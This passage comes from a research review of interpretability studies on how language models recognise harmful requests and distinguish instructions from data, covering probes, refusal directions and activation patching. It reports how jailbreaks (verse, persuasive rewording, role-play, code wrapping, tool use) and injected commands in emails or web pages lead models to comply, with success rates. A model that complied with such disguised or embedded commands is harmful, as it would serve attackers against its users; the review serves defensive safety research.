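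Real probes miss some requests. Suppose the model recognises 70 requests, but the probe detects only half of them at random. It flags 35, which makes recognition look poor. But it also flags only 14 of the 28 requests the model refuses, which suggests it is missing requests the model recognises. If the model refuses only requests it recognises as harmful, the probe's detection rate is about 14 / 28, or 50%, and the corrected estimate of recognition is 35 / 0.5 = 70. This correction fails if the model refuses anything oddly phrased, which can be checked using the harmless reworded requests. It also fails if a strong harm signal makes both a flag and a refusal more likely, which seems plausible.

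A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests at a useful cut-off. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.982 for probes on 12 small models. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught about 80% of harmful ones. The guard model ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts but caught only 30%.

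### Separate signals for harm and refusal

What a probe measures depends on which classes it compares and where in the model it compares them. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the tokens just after the user's instruction. Removing the resulting direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts. Other researchers often treated this direction as a measure of whether a model recognises harm.

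Later work has revised both the idea of a single refusal direction and its use as a measure of harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks that a model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees). Yet adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way, for both harmless and harmful prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

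*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction from any language covered by safety training also works in the others. The bookshop assistant that reveals the murderer when asked in Welsh might therefore have a working refusal direction that the question fails to activate.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that harm and refusal have separate signals, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the tags that follow the instruction. Activations for harmful requests tended to cluster together at the end of the instruction, even when the model answered the requests. At the end of the prompt, activations for the harmful requests that the model answered were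 instead closer to those for harmless requests that it answered.

They then asked models whether a given request could cause harm. Moving the activations for a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes. Moving them along the refusal direction generally did not change the answer, although it made models refuse when they were given the request without this question. The harm direction therefore affects a model's judgement of a request, which a probe alone could not have shown.

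Zhao and colleagues also examined harmful requests that had been reworded persuasively and had got past the model Qwen2. Qwen2's own harm signal identified 75% of them as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, identified 17.8%. So Qwen2 seems to have recognised the harm in most of the requests it wrongly answered. The models in this study had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether much smaller ones do the same.

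#### Different disguises weaken different signals

Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, role-play suppressed only the refusal signal, rephrasing suppressed only the harm signal, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. The model complied with the rephrased requests even though its refusal signal was active, which is hard to explain with any simple account of refusal.

The harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and differed most in layers 20 to 28, so a probe at layer 12 could easily pick up one signal instead of the other.

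Some of the weak harm signals may reflect which token a request ends with, rather than a failure to recognise harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harm directions from 75 training runs, read at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of the runs, that token's identity explained the projections onto the direction. Chua and colleagues read their harm direction at the same position, and disguising a request often changes how it ends. Adding the same neutral closing sentence to every request would help to rule out this explanation.

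#### The same request with tools available

Giving a model tools can also weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmful requests, first in ordinary conversation and then with software tools available and an instruction to use them. Probes could still easily detect harmfulness in the activations when tools were available, but it took a considerably stronger harm signal to trigger refusal than in conversation.

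The study includes two sizes from each of three families. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Conversation | With tools | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 29.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 9.6 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 60.7 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 78.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 67.3 | 27.3 |

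Small models lost more refusals than large ones only in the Llama family, which is some evidence against the idea that small models generally have a weaker link between recognition and refusal. However, the requests were not disguised, and even the smallest models had 8 billion parameters.

### Verse and prose in Qwen3-14B

Many harmful requests get past models when written as poems, for reasons that aren't obvious. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the attention parts of a model's layers. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 in verse. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the verse ones.

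The team recorded how strongly the model attended to each part of the prompt while it wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. They averaged these values over three stages of writing, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, such as punctuation and figurative language. They then trained linear probes on the resulting 72 numbers per request (3 × 4 × 6).

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | AUROC |
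|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, prose only | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, verse only | 65.8% | 0.722 |

More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that a failure to recognise poems as poems does not explain why they succeed. That seems right, though length may partly explain the near-perfect score for format. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and a longer prompt usually leaves less attention for each token.

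The weak safety scores are more surprising, because the model was already writing its refusal or unsafe answer when the researchers took the measurements. But these scores give little evidence about whether the model recognised the harm, because all the requests were harmful and the probes never had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model could have recognised every request as harmful and still refused only some. Attention is also only one part of each layer, and Weng and colleagues found that the MLPs contribute much of the push towards refusal.

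A small experiment in the same study fits the surface-cue account better. When the researchers added rhyme to 30 prose requests, seven refusals became unsafe answers. In all seven, they had replaced explicit words to make the rhyme, and they concluded that the loss of those words, not the rhyme, caused the change.

### Intent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Some requests are harmful only because of the reason behind them. For example, someone who asks how to unlock a phone may have forgotten their own passcode or may want to read an ex-partner's messages. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes an exploratory test of 24 such requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with a harmless reason, no reason or a harmful reason.

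| Reason given | Refused |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 33% |
| None | 62% |
| Harmful | 71% |

A direction in the model's activations separated harmless from harmful reasons for a request with an AUROC of 0.76. In deep layers, requests without a reason fell on the harmful side of this direction when the model refused them and on the harmless side when it answered them.

So even a small model seems to represent intent to some degree. But it still refused a third of the requests with a harmless reason, and its refusals with a harmful reason and with no reason differed by only two requests out of 24. With so few requests, the margin of error on the AUROC is about ±0.14, and choosing the layer where the direction worked best may have raised the score.

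The direction could also reflect refusal instead of intent. The model refused requests with harmful reasons twice as often as those with harmless ones, and the direction came from the token just before the answer, near where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Comparing harmful and harmless reasons only among requests that the model refused could separate the two. Running the test on larger Qwen2.5 models would show whether the ability to recognise harmful intent in different wording grows with size.

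### Comparing model sizes

Model size seems to make little difference to whether a probe can detect harm in plain requests. For each of four model families, Llorente-Saguer tested a base model, a post-trained model and a version with refusal removed. These 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The probes were trained on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the lowest AUROC was 0.970. In larger Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.99.

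Removing refusal changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. These models are an extreme case of recognising harm without acting on it, because they no longer refuse harmful prompts but their activations still distinguish those prompts from harmless ones.

But the high scores may partly reflect how people wrote the prompts. Nearly all the harmful training prompts originally ended with a full stop and the harmless ones didn't, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting the probes, but differences in vocabulary and style remained, and the baselines didn't include a classifier based on word counts. The study also didn't test disguised wording.

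Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a harder test on seven models from three families. They trained probes on one collection of harmful questions and one of harmless instructions, then tested them on other collections. Every probe was at least 99% accurate on new examples from the training collections. The table shows each probe's accuracy on the other collections.

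| Model | Harmless (Dolly) | Harmful (HarmBench) | Harmful (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.4 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

If larger models represented harm more independently of wording, probes trained on them should have carried over better. In the Gemma and Llama families, probes trained on larger models did worse on both harmful collections. In the Qwen family, the probe trained on the mid-sized model did best. These results are some evidence against the claim that smaller models represent harm less abstractly.

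This isn't strong evidence, though. All the scores could have shifted in the new collections, so that harmful requests fell below the cut-off but still ranked above harmless ones. Measuring AUROC would have shown whether this happened. The probes may also have relied on a poor cue when the activations contained a better one. When the researchers asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time.

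A test of the surface-cue account would use plain and reworded versions of the same requests across several sizes of one model family. Llorente-Saguer varied size but didn't reword the requests, and Wang, Wei and colleagues changed the requests themselves along with the wording, so neither study ran this test.

### How probes mislead

#### Trigger words and format

Wang, Wei and colleagues showed that their probes relied on format by replacing the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When the researchers also paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them. The probes also responded to trigger words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary.

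A better design puts the same alarming words in both harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450 prompts in which a word such as "kill" may refer to a computer process or a person. He divided the prompts into eight groups, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so the test group's characteristic words were absent from the probe's training data. He also trained text-only classifiers on words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

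In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they were using information beyond the text's vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. With disguised requests, missing a harmful prompt matters more than flagging a harmless one, and a probe that relies partly on how harmful a prompt sounds will tend to miss harmful prompts that sound innocent.

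#### Information that the model does not use

A probe can find patterns that play no part in the model's behaviour. A linear probe with d weights can almost always separate d examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model represents each token with 896 numbers, so a perfect score on 200 training prompts would not be evidence that the model recognises harmful intent, and only the score on prompts the probe wasn't trained on is informative.

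A wider model gives the probe more numbers to work with, which complicates comparisons between model sizes. One remedy is to compress every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probes. Researchers should also use the same kind of probe and the same number of examples for each model. More powerful probes don't necessarily help. Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, and it also failed when they removed the harmful content but kept the structure.

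#### Layers and positions

Layers don't correspond across model sizes, even when their position is measured as a fraction of total depth. The layer that Tsatsos fixed for each model was about two thirds of the way through the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, but five sixths of the way through the 14-billion-parameter one. It's fairer to choose the layer separately for each model, using only plain requests.

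Several studies report that harm is easier to detect in deeper layers. *NeuroBreak* (2025) used prompts modified by attacks and found that probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average projection of harmful prompts onto the harm direction kept rising from layer 8 to layer 32. Larger projections don't always mean better recognition, because activations tend to grow in later layers. Dividing each projection by the spread of projections in its layer would correct for this.

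A probe on the first layer is also a useful control, because the model has done very little processing by then. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that such probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar collections. High accuracy on plain requests therefore doesn't require much understanding.

The token position matters as much as the layer. Llorente-Saguer compared a harm direction based on the last token with one based on the highest value that each activation reached anywhere in the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. Removing the last-token direction barely affected detection by the other method, so neither should be treated as the only harm direction. Taking the highest value is also risky for disguised requests, because a longer text gives each activation more chances to reach a high value. Testing harmless texts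 of the same length would show how large this effect is.

#### Translating activations into text

Probes can only detect properties that researchers choose in advance, such as harmfulness or source role. Newer tools translate activations into ordinary text, so they might reveal that a model has understood a disguised request in a way nobody thought to test. But they might describe one model's activations more accurately than another's. Before using them to compare models of different sizes, researchers would need to check their accuracy on each model with plainly worded requests.

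## Probing whether a model takes text as an instruction or as data

A probe for harm is of little use against embedded instructions because the command may be harmless, like the line in the picnic email. The model has to represent the command's source role, meaning whether it is an order or just data. Researchers have built probes for source role and found that a text's style can outweigh the tag marking where it came from. However, the best-controlled tests cover only one or two model sizes per family.

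### Role tags

Current chat models use up to five kinds of role tag, which mark the operator's standing instructions (the system role), the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and the output of tools such as a web browser. When the office worker asks for a summary, the request arrives under a user tag and the picnic email under a tool tag. Software adds these tags, so the sender of an email normally can't change them, but can choose how the email is written.

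A probe trained on ordinary conversations can't separate a text's tag from its style. Text under a user tag usually sounds like a person asking for something, and text under a tool tag usually looks like a web page or a list of records. A probe could learn either the tag or the style and score equally well on new conversations. If it then labelled the line in the picnic email as user text, we couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the line for the user's or the probe had just learned what requests sound like.

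### One text under five tags

Ye and colleagues solved this by keeping the text the same and changing only the tag:

1. They took 250 passages from collections of web text that contain no chat conversations.
2. They placed each passage under all five tags, which gave 1,250 examples.
3. They recorded the activations for the passage's tokens, leaving out the tokens of the tag itself.
4. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the tag from a single token's activations.

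Every passage appears under every tag, so the probe can't use its wording to identify the tag. Random filler also keeps the passage's position from varying with the tag.

For activations h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The sum runs over all roles, and training sets the weights w and constants b. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

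They then measured both for real user messages, first under the correct tag and then under a tool tag. If Userness depended only on the tag, it would fall to almost zero under the tool tag.

| Model | Userness, user tag | Userness, tool tag | Toolness, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
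| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88%. The probes were trained only to tell tags apart, so the models must represent user-like style much as they represent a user tag. Removing all the tags also made little difference. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with none.

Ye and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. Their probes measure only the directions that separate tags in neutral web text, and the model could still represent the true tag along another direction. To check, one could train a new probe to distinguish user tags from tool tags using only user-style text, with half of it under each tag. If the probe worked, the model would still contain the information needed to resist the command,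 even if it doesn't use it.

The position of text, like its style, can compete with tags as a cue to its role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Any comparison of roles therefore has to keep the position of the text fixed.

### Does mistaking the speaker lead to compliance?

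Ye and colleagues ran their agent experiment only on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command. They used the same command in all 1,000 trials and varied only the text around it. They measured Userness on the command's tokens, before the agent responded. The agent followed the command in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

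The surrounding text might have made the agent more compliant for some other reason and raised Userness as a side effect. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that also included the role the surrounding text suggested. Userness still predicted compliance, and a rise of 10 percentage points went with about 1.8 times the odds of following the command (e^0.601). This makes the side-effect explanation less likely, but ruling it out would require changing the activations directly.

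Mistaking the speaker also can't easily explain why gpt-oss-20b followed 26% of ordinary embedded instructions when the larger gpt-oss-120b followed no more than 2%. User-style text under a tool tag had almost the same Userness in both models, at 87.6% and 85.2%. If anything, the tag mattered more in the smaller model, where it lowered Userness by 12 points, compared with 3 in the larger one. The larger model may resist because it recognises familiar attacks, which Ye and colleagues think is current models' main defence. The comparison is imperfect because they measured Userness on ordinary messages, not on the commands in the attacks.

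### The same command as an order or a note

Yu and colleagues asked whether a model registers what the user wants done with a command. They put the same command into four kinds of message:

| | Plain | Quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76. | Execute this request: "Calculate 24 plus 76." |
| Data | Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76. | Summarize this note: "Calculate 24 plus 76." |

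Combining 60 commands, six sets of paraphrases, two roles and two formats gave 1,440 prompts for each model. A probe read the activations at the last token before the model's response.

People often put quotation marks around text they want processed, so a probe might learn to treat anything in quotation marks as data. The strictest test therefore reversed the link between role and format, so that if quotation marks enclosed data in training, they enclosed instructions in the test. The researchers also trained a classifier only on seven structural features, such as length, position, punctuation and format, and not on activations. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

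| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Structural features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commands | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New paraphrases | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| Role and format reversed | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |

The probes lost little accuracy under the reversal, so they were not relying mainly on quotation marks. But the reversal may have been a weak test. If quotation marks had perfectly predicted the label in training, a classifier that relied on them would have ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, with an AUROC near 0. The structural classifier had access to the format and still scored about 0.5, so it probably hadn't learned a strong link between quotation marks and the label.

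A more serious problem is that the structural classifier couldn't see any words. The prompt contains the request to execute or summarise, so a simple word-based classifier might also have done well. The probe may also be detecting which task the user wants, rather than whether the command is an instruction or data. Adding notes that contain no command would help to separate these possibilities. A probe for source role should distinguish "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76" from a request to carry out the same sum, but it should not classify a note about the weather as either kind of command.

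The signal is somewhat related to behaviour. Yu and colleagues took the direction that separates instructions from data in these prompts and applied it, unchanged, to 192 agent runs that contained attacks. The agent had followed the embedded instruction in half of the runs. In layer 24, the direction separated those runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.835, but in layers 4 to 8 it did little better than chance.

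### Who is speaking and what the command is for

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Ye and colleagues measured which speaker a text resembles inside the model, and their results suggest that models confuse the source of a text. Yu and colleagues measured whether models distinguish commands the user wants carried out from commands that are only data, and their results suggest that models do this very well. All of Yu and colleagues' prompts were single messages from the user, so the speaker never changed.

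Speaker and standing usually go together, but they can come apart:

| | The user wants it carried out | The user wants it processed |
|---|---|---|
| The user wrote it | The office worker types "Reply to everyone that lunch is at noon" | The office worker pastes in a draft containing that line and asks for a translation |
| Someone else wrote it | The office worker says to do whatever the picnic email asks | The office worker asks for a summary of the picnic email |

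Identifying the speaker correctly isn't always enough to tell a model whether to follow a piece of text. In the pasted draft, a model could correctly identify the user as the speaker and still mistakenly obey the line. And when the user asks it to do what the email says, a model that never obeys text under a tool tag would be unhelpful.

The two cases where speaker and standing disagree would make a good test of the probes. A speaker probe should label the line in the pasted draft as user text, while a standing probe should label it as data. If both probes gave the same answer in all four cases, they would probably be detecting the same signal. Neither team ran this comparison, which would also show which signal better predicts the model's behavior, and so which one a small model would need to improve.

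### Harmless text in the same template

Any of these probes can look better than it is if attacks and harmless texts come in different formats. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) put both into the same template, which has one field for the user's task and another for outside content. They compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless texts on both Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

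Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probe to measure how much the outside content resembles system text. Its AUROC was 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma, which is well above chance but too weak for a reliable detector. They did not run the probe without the matched template, so we can't tell from their study how much the matching lowered the score.

Their most useful result came from separating successful attacks from failed ones. The table gives the AUROC of five internal signals for distinguishing attacks from the same set of harmless texts.

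| What the signal measures | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injected command | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention to the outside content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Resemblance to system text (role probe) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Recent exposure to an attack | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

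The first two signals were stronger for failed attacks, perhaps because a model that detects an attack is more likely to resist it. The role probe's signal was stronger for successful attacks on both models, as expected if misidentifying the speaker leads a model to comply.

Overall AUROC can mislead comparisons between model sizes because it depends on how many attacks succeed. On Qwen, 40% succeeded. If the role probe's separate scores for successful and failed attacks stayed the same, its overall AUROC would be 0.650 with 10% of attacks succeeding and 0.765 with 70%. A model could therefore seem to have a clearer role signal just because it follows more embedded instructions. Researchers should report the scores for successful and failed attacks separately.

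#### How much matching matters

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) makes the missing before-and-after comparison using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. It tests whether probes can detect when the agent has just read injected text, which is a simpler question than what role the model assigns to that text.

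In the usual evaluation, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier given only seven facts, such as the step number and the length of the tool's output, and no model activations reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in this evaluation. The researchers then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack. For applications included in the probes' training data, this lowered the seven-fact classifier's AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the standard probe's median AUROC from 0.99 to 0.87.

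They also tested "look-alikes", which have an attack's formatting but a harmless message, and ordinary instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data greatly reduced false alarms. The table shows the median percentage of harmless cases that the probes flagged across six models.

| Harmless case | Standard probe | Improved classifier, standard data | Same classifier, matched data |
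|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 59 | 17 |
| Look-alikes | 98 | 95 | 11 |
| Instructions to human readers | 90 | 81 | 33 |

Most of the improvement came from the training data. But in applications not included in training, the matched data also made the probe miss more attacks. It flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It still ranked these attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, so much of the problem was the placement of the cut-off. Comparisons of model size should therefore use AUROC against clean twins rather than the share of texts flagged at a fixed cut-off.

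Even a good score against clean twins doesn't show that a probe detects source role. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-based classifier on the matched data, and it separated AgentDojo's attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe did. Matching removes shortcuts based on timing and format, but a classifier can still use the attack's words.

### What the existing studies say about size

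Ye and colleagues probed no model below 20 billion parameters. The reversed-format test covered two models from different families, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect exposure, meaning whether an agent's latest tool result contained an attack. The AUROC was 0.979 for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.977 for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so size seems to make no difference here. However, Kale and Vishwanath based their standard probe on this method, and their seven-fact classifier came close to that probe's scores without using a language model. The test is therefore too easy to reveal a difference between models.

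Yu and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 by testing whether a probe could classify prompts from templates it had not been trained on. This test is less strict than the one with reversed formats.

| Model | Harmless tasks done correctly | Embedded instructions followed | First layer where the probe was perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% | 8 of 28 |
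| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% | 4 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% | 4 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (compressed) | 100% | 42.5% | 8 of 48 |

The probe reached 100% accuracy in an early layer at every model size, so this test was also too easy to show a trend. In a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe was 88% accurate at layer 0, which suggests that it could get much of the answer from surface cues. The rate at which models followed the instructions mostly rose with size, and the smallest model's low rate may partly reflect its difficulty with the tasks.

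In a harder and more informative test from the same study, the probe had to distinguish trusted system memory from untrusted text that the model had retrieved from memory. At layer 0, its accuracy on new templates was about 50%, or chance, in both models. Accuracy peaked at 93.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 95.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The two models have the same number of layers, so the larger model's extra width seems to have added little. This is modest evidence that small models represent source role nearly as well as larger ones.

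In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much authority the system tag adds to an instruction. They gave models pairs of conflicting instructions about matters such as format, for example bulleted or numbered lists. They measured how often a model followed the instruction in the system message, then subtracted how often it favoured the same instruction when both came in the user's message.

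In the Gemma 4 family, the difference was −3 percentage points for the E2B model, 19 for E4B and 45 for the 31-billion-parameter model. Every model followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the small ones could carry them out. This is the best evidence so far that smaller models are less affected by tags. But it covers only three models and tests the boundary between system and user text, while embedded instructions usually cross the boundary between user and tool text. The effect also depends on model family, since the system tag lowered compliance by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than Gemma 4 E4B.

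If both findings hold up, small models may register who is speaking and then give it too little weight, which would support the weak-link account more than the speaker account. Larger models can fail in this way too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from Llama 3.1 8B's activations which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, although the model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. (The type of conflict, its wording and its order predicted 80% of outcomes without any activations, so 80% is the baseline to beat.)

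### Running the test across one family

The Qwen3 family is a good choice for a proper test, and Ye and colleagues have already applied their method to one of its models. The main comparison should be among the five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, because they were trained most similarly.

Researchers would first train role probes for each model on the same web passages, with the same five tags and with activations compressed to the same number of dimensions. They should then check how well each probe identifies tags on new passages. If the probe for Qwen3-0.6B barely distinguishes the tags even in neutral text, that is itself a finding, and the model's Userness scores shouldn't be compared with those of larger models.

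They would then write each command in two styles, once as a user would type it and once in the style of the surrounding document, and place both versions under a user tag and a tool tag. All four versions should appear at the same position. The researchers would convert Userness to log-odds, written ℓ, and average these over the command's tokens. With the style as the first subscript and the tag as the second (U for user, D for document, T for tool), the effects are

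tag effect = ½[(ℓ_UU − ℓ_UT) + (ℓ_DU − ℓ_DT)]

style effect = ½[(ℓ_UU − ℓ_DU) + (ℓ_UT − ℓ_DT)]

The tag's share is the tag effect divided by the sum of the two. Here is an example with invented values:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| User style, user tag | 3 | 3 |
| User style, tool tag | 2 | −1 |
| Document style, user tag | −1 | 1 |
| Document style, tool tag | −2 | −3 |
| Tag effect | 1 | 4 |
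| Style effect | 4 | 2 |
| Tag's share | 20% | 67% |

A user-style command under a tool tag has a Userness of about 88% in the small model (log-odds of 2) and 27% in the large one (log-odds of −1). The share is safer to compare than Userness itself, because some probes give more extreme probabilities than others. Doubling all of a model's log-odds would not change its share. The share means little if both effects are close to zero.

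The reversed-format test should also be run on the same models, with role and format perfectly correlated in training and a word-based classifier as a baseline. All 24 versions of a command should be kept together in either the training data or the test data. Margins of error should be based on the number of commands, because versions of the same command are not independent. Sixty commands may be too few to detect a small difference between model sizes.

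Finally, the test would give each model harmless embedded commands like the one in the picnic email, with a matching clean version of each case. It should count only commands that the model carries out when the user gives them openly. The speaker account predicts that the tag's share will be lower in small models, and that small and large models with similar Userness for a command will follow it about equally often. The weak-link account fits better if small models follow more commands even at the same Userness, and the command's standing can be read from their activations as well as from those of large models. If the larger models follow more commands, as they did on DistractionIF, the tag's share could show whether they also rely more on style or just treat more of the document as a request.

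## Changing activations to test for cause

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe can read a property that a model's later layers never use. Researchers therefore also change the activations and see whether the output changes. Such experiments have found late layers where editing a single direction changes a model's choice. They don't yet show that weak recognition makes small models follow disguised instructions, because they did not match the strength of the relevant signal across model sizes.

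### Signals that a model doesn't use

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that predicts from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a statement is true, and compared the information the probe uses with the information the model uses. The researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answers responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

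An edit can also show no effect because the rate of the behavior is already near zero and has little room to fall. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but small edits along its direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials per condition. One of the models already gave no truthful answers before the edit, so the test could have detected only an increase. Similarly, if a small model rarely follows disguised instructions, no edit can lower its following rate much.

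### Activation patching step by step

Yu and colleagues used activation patching on a simple task with two tools, one for the weather and one for calculations. The model had to reply with only the name of the tool it needed. They built 100 pairs of requests of equal length, such as "Show me the weather in Reykjavik now" (the donor) and "Could you compute 24 plus 76?" (the recipient). The procedure for each pair is:

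1. Run the donor and save its residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer. Call this list of numbers hᴰ.
2. Run the recipient as far as the same layer and position, where its residual stream is h.
3. Replace h with hᴰ and let the remaining layers run as usual. The recipient's text and the model's weights stay the same.
4. Compare the model's logits, or raw scores, for the two tool names.

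The margin is m = z_donor − z_recipient, where z_donor and z_recipient are the logits for the tools that the donor and recipient need. The effect of the patch is the change in m. If m goes from negative to positive, the model's choice has flipped from the recipient's tool to the donor's.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the average margin was −7.95 before patching, so the recipient's tool was about 2,800 times as probable as the donor's (e^7.95). Patching at layer 16 raised the margin to +6.36, so the donor's tool was then about 580 times as probable as the recipient's.

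It is unsurprising when patching a very late layer flips the model's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the whole final state at the last position has exactly the same effect on the next token as replacing the entire input. It is more informative to test how early a patch works and which part of the state it needs.

### Swapping only the role component

To answer the second question, Yu and colleagues split the patch in two. They used the role direction d from their probing experiments, which is the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data, scaled to length 1. They then swapped either the component along d or everything else:

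h_role = h + d dᵀ(hᴰ − h)

h_rest = h + (I − d dᵀ)(hᴰ − h)

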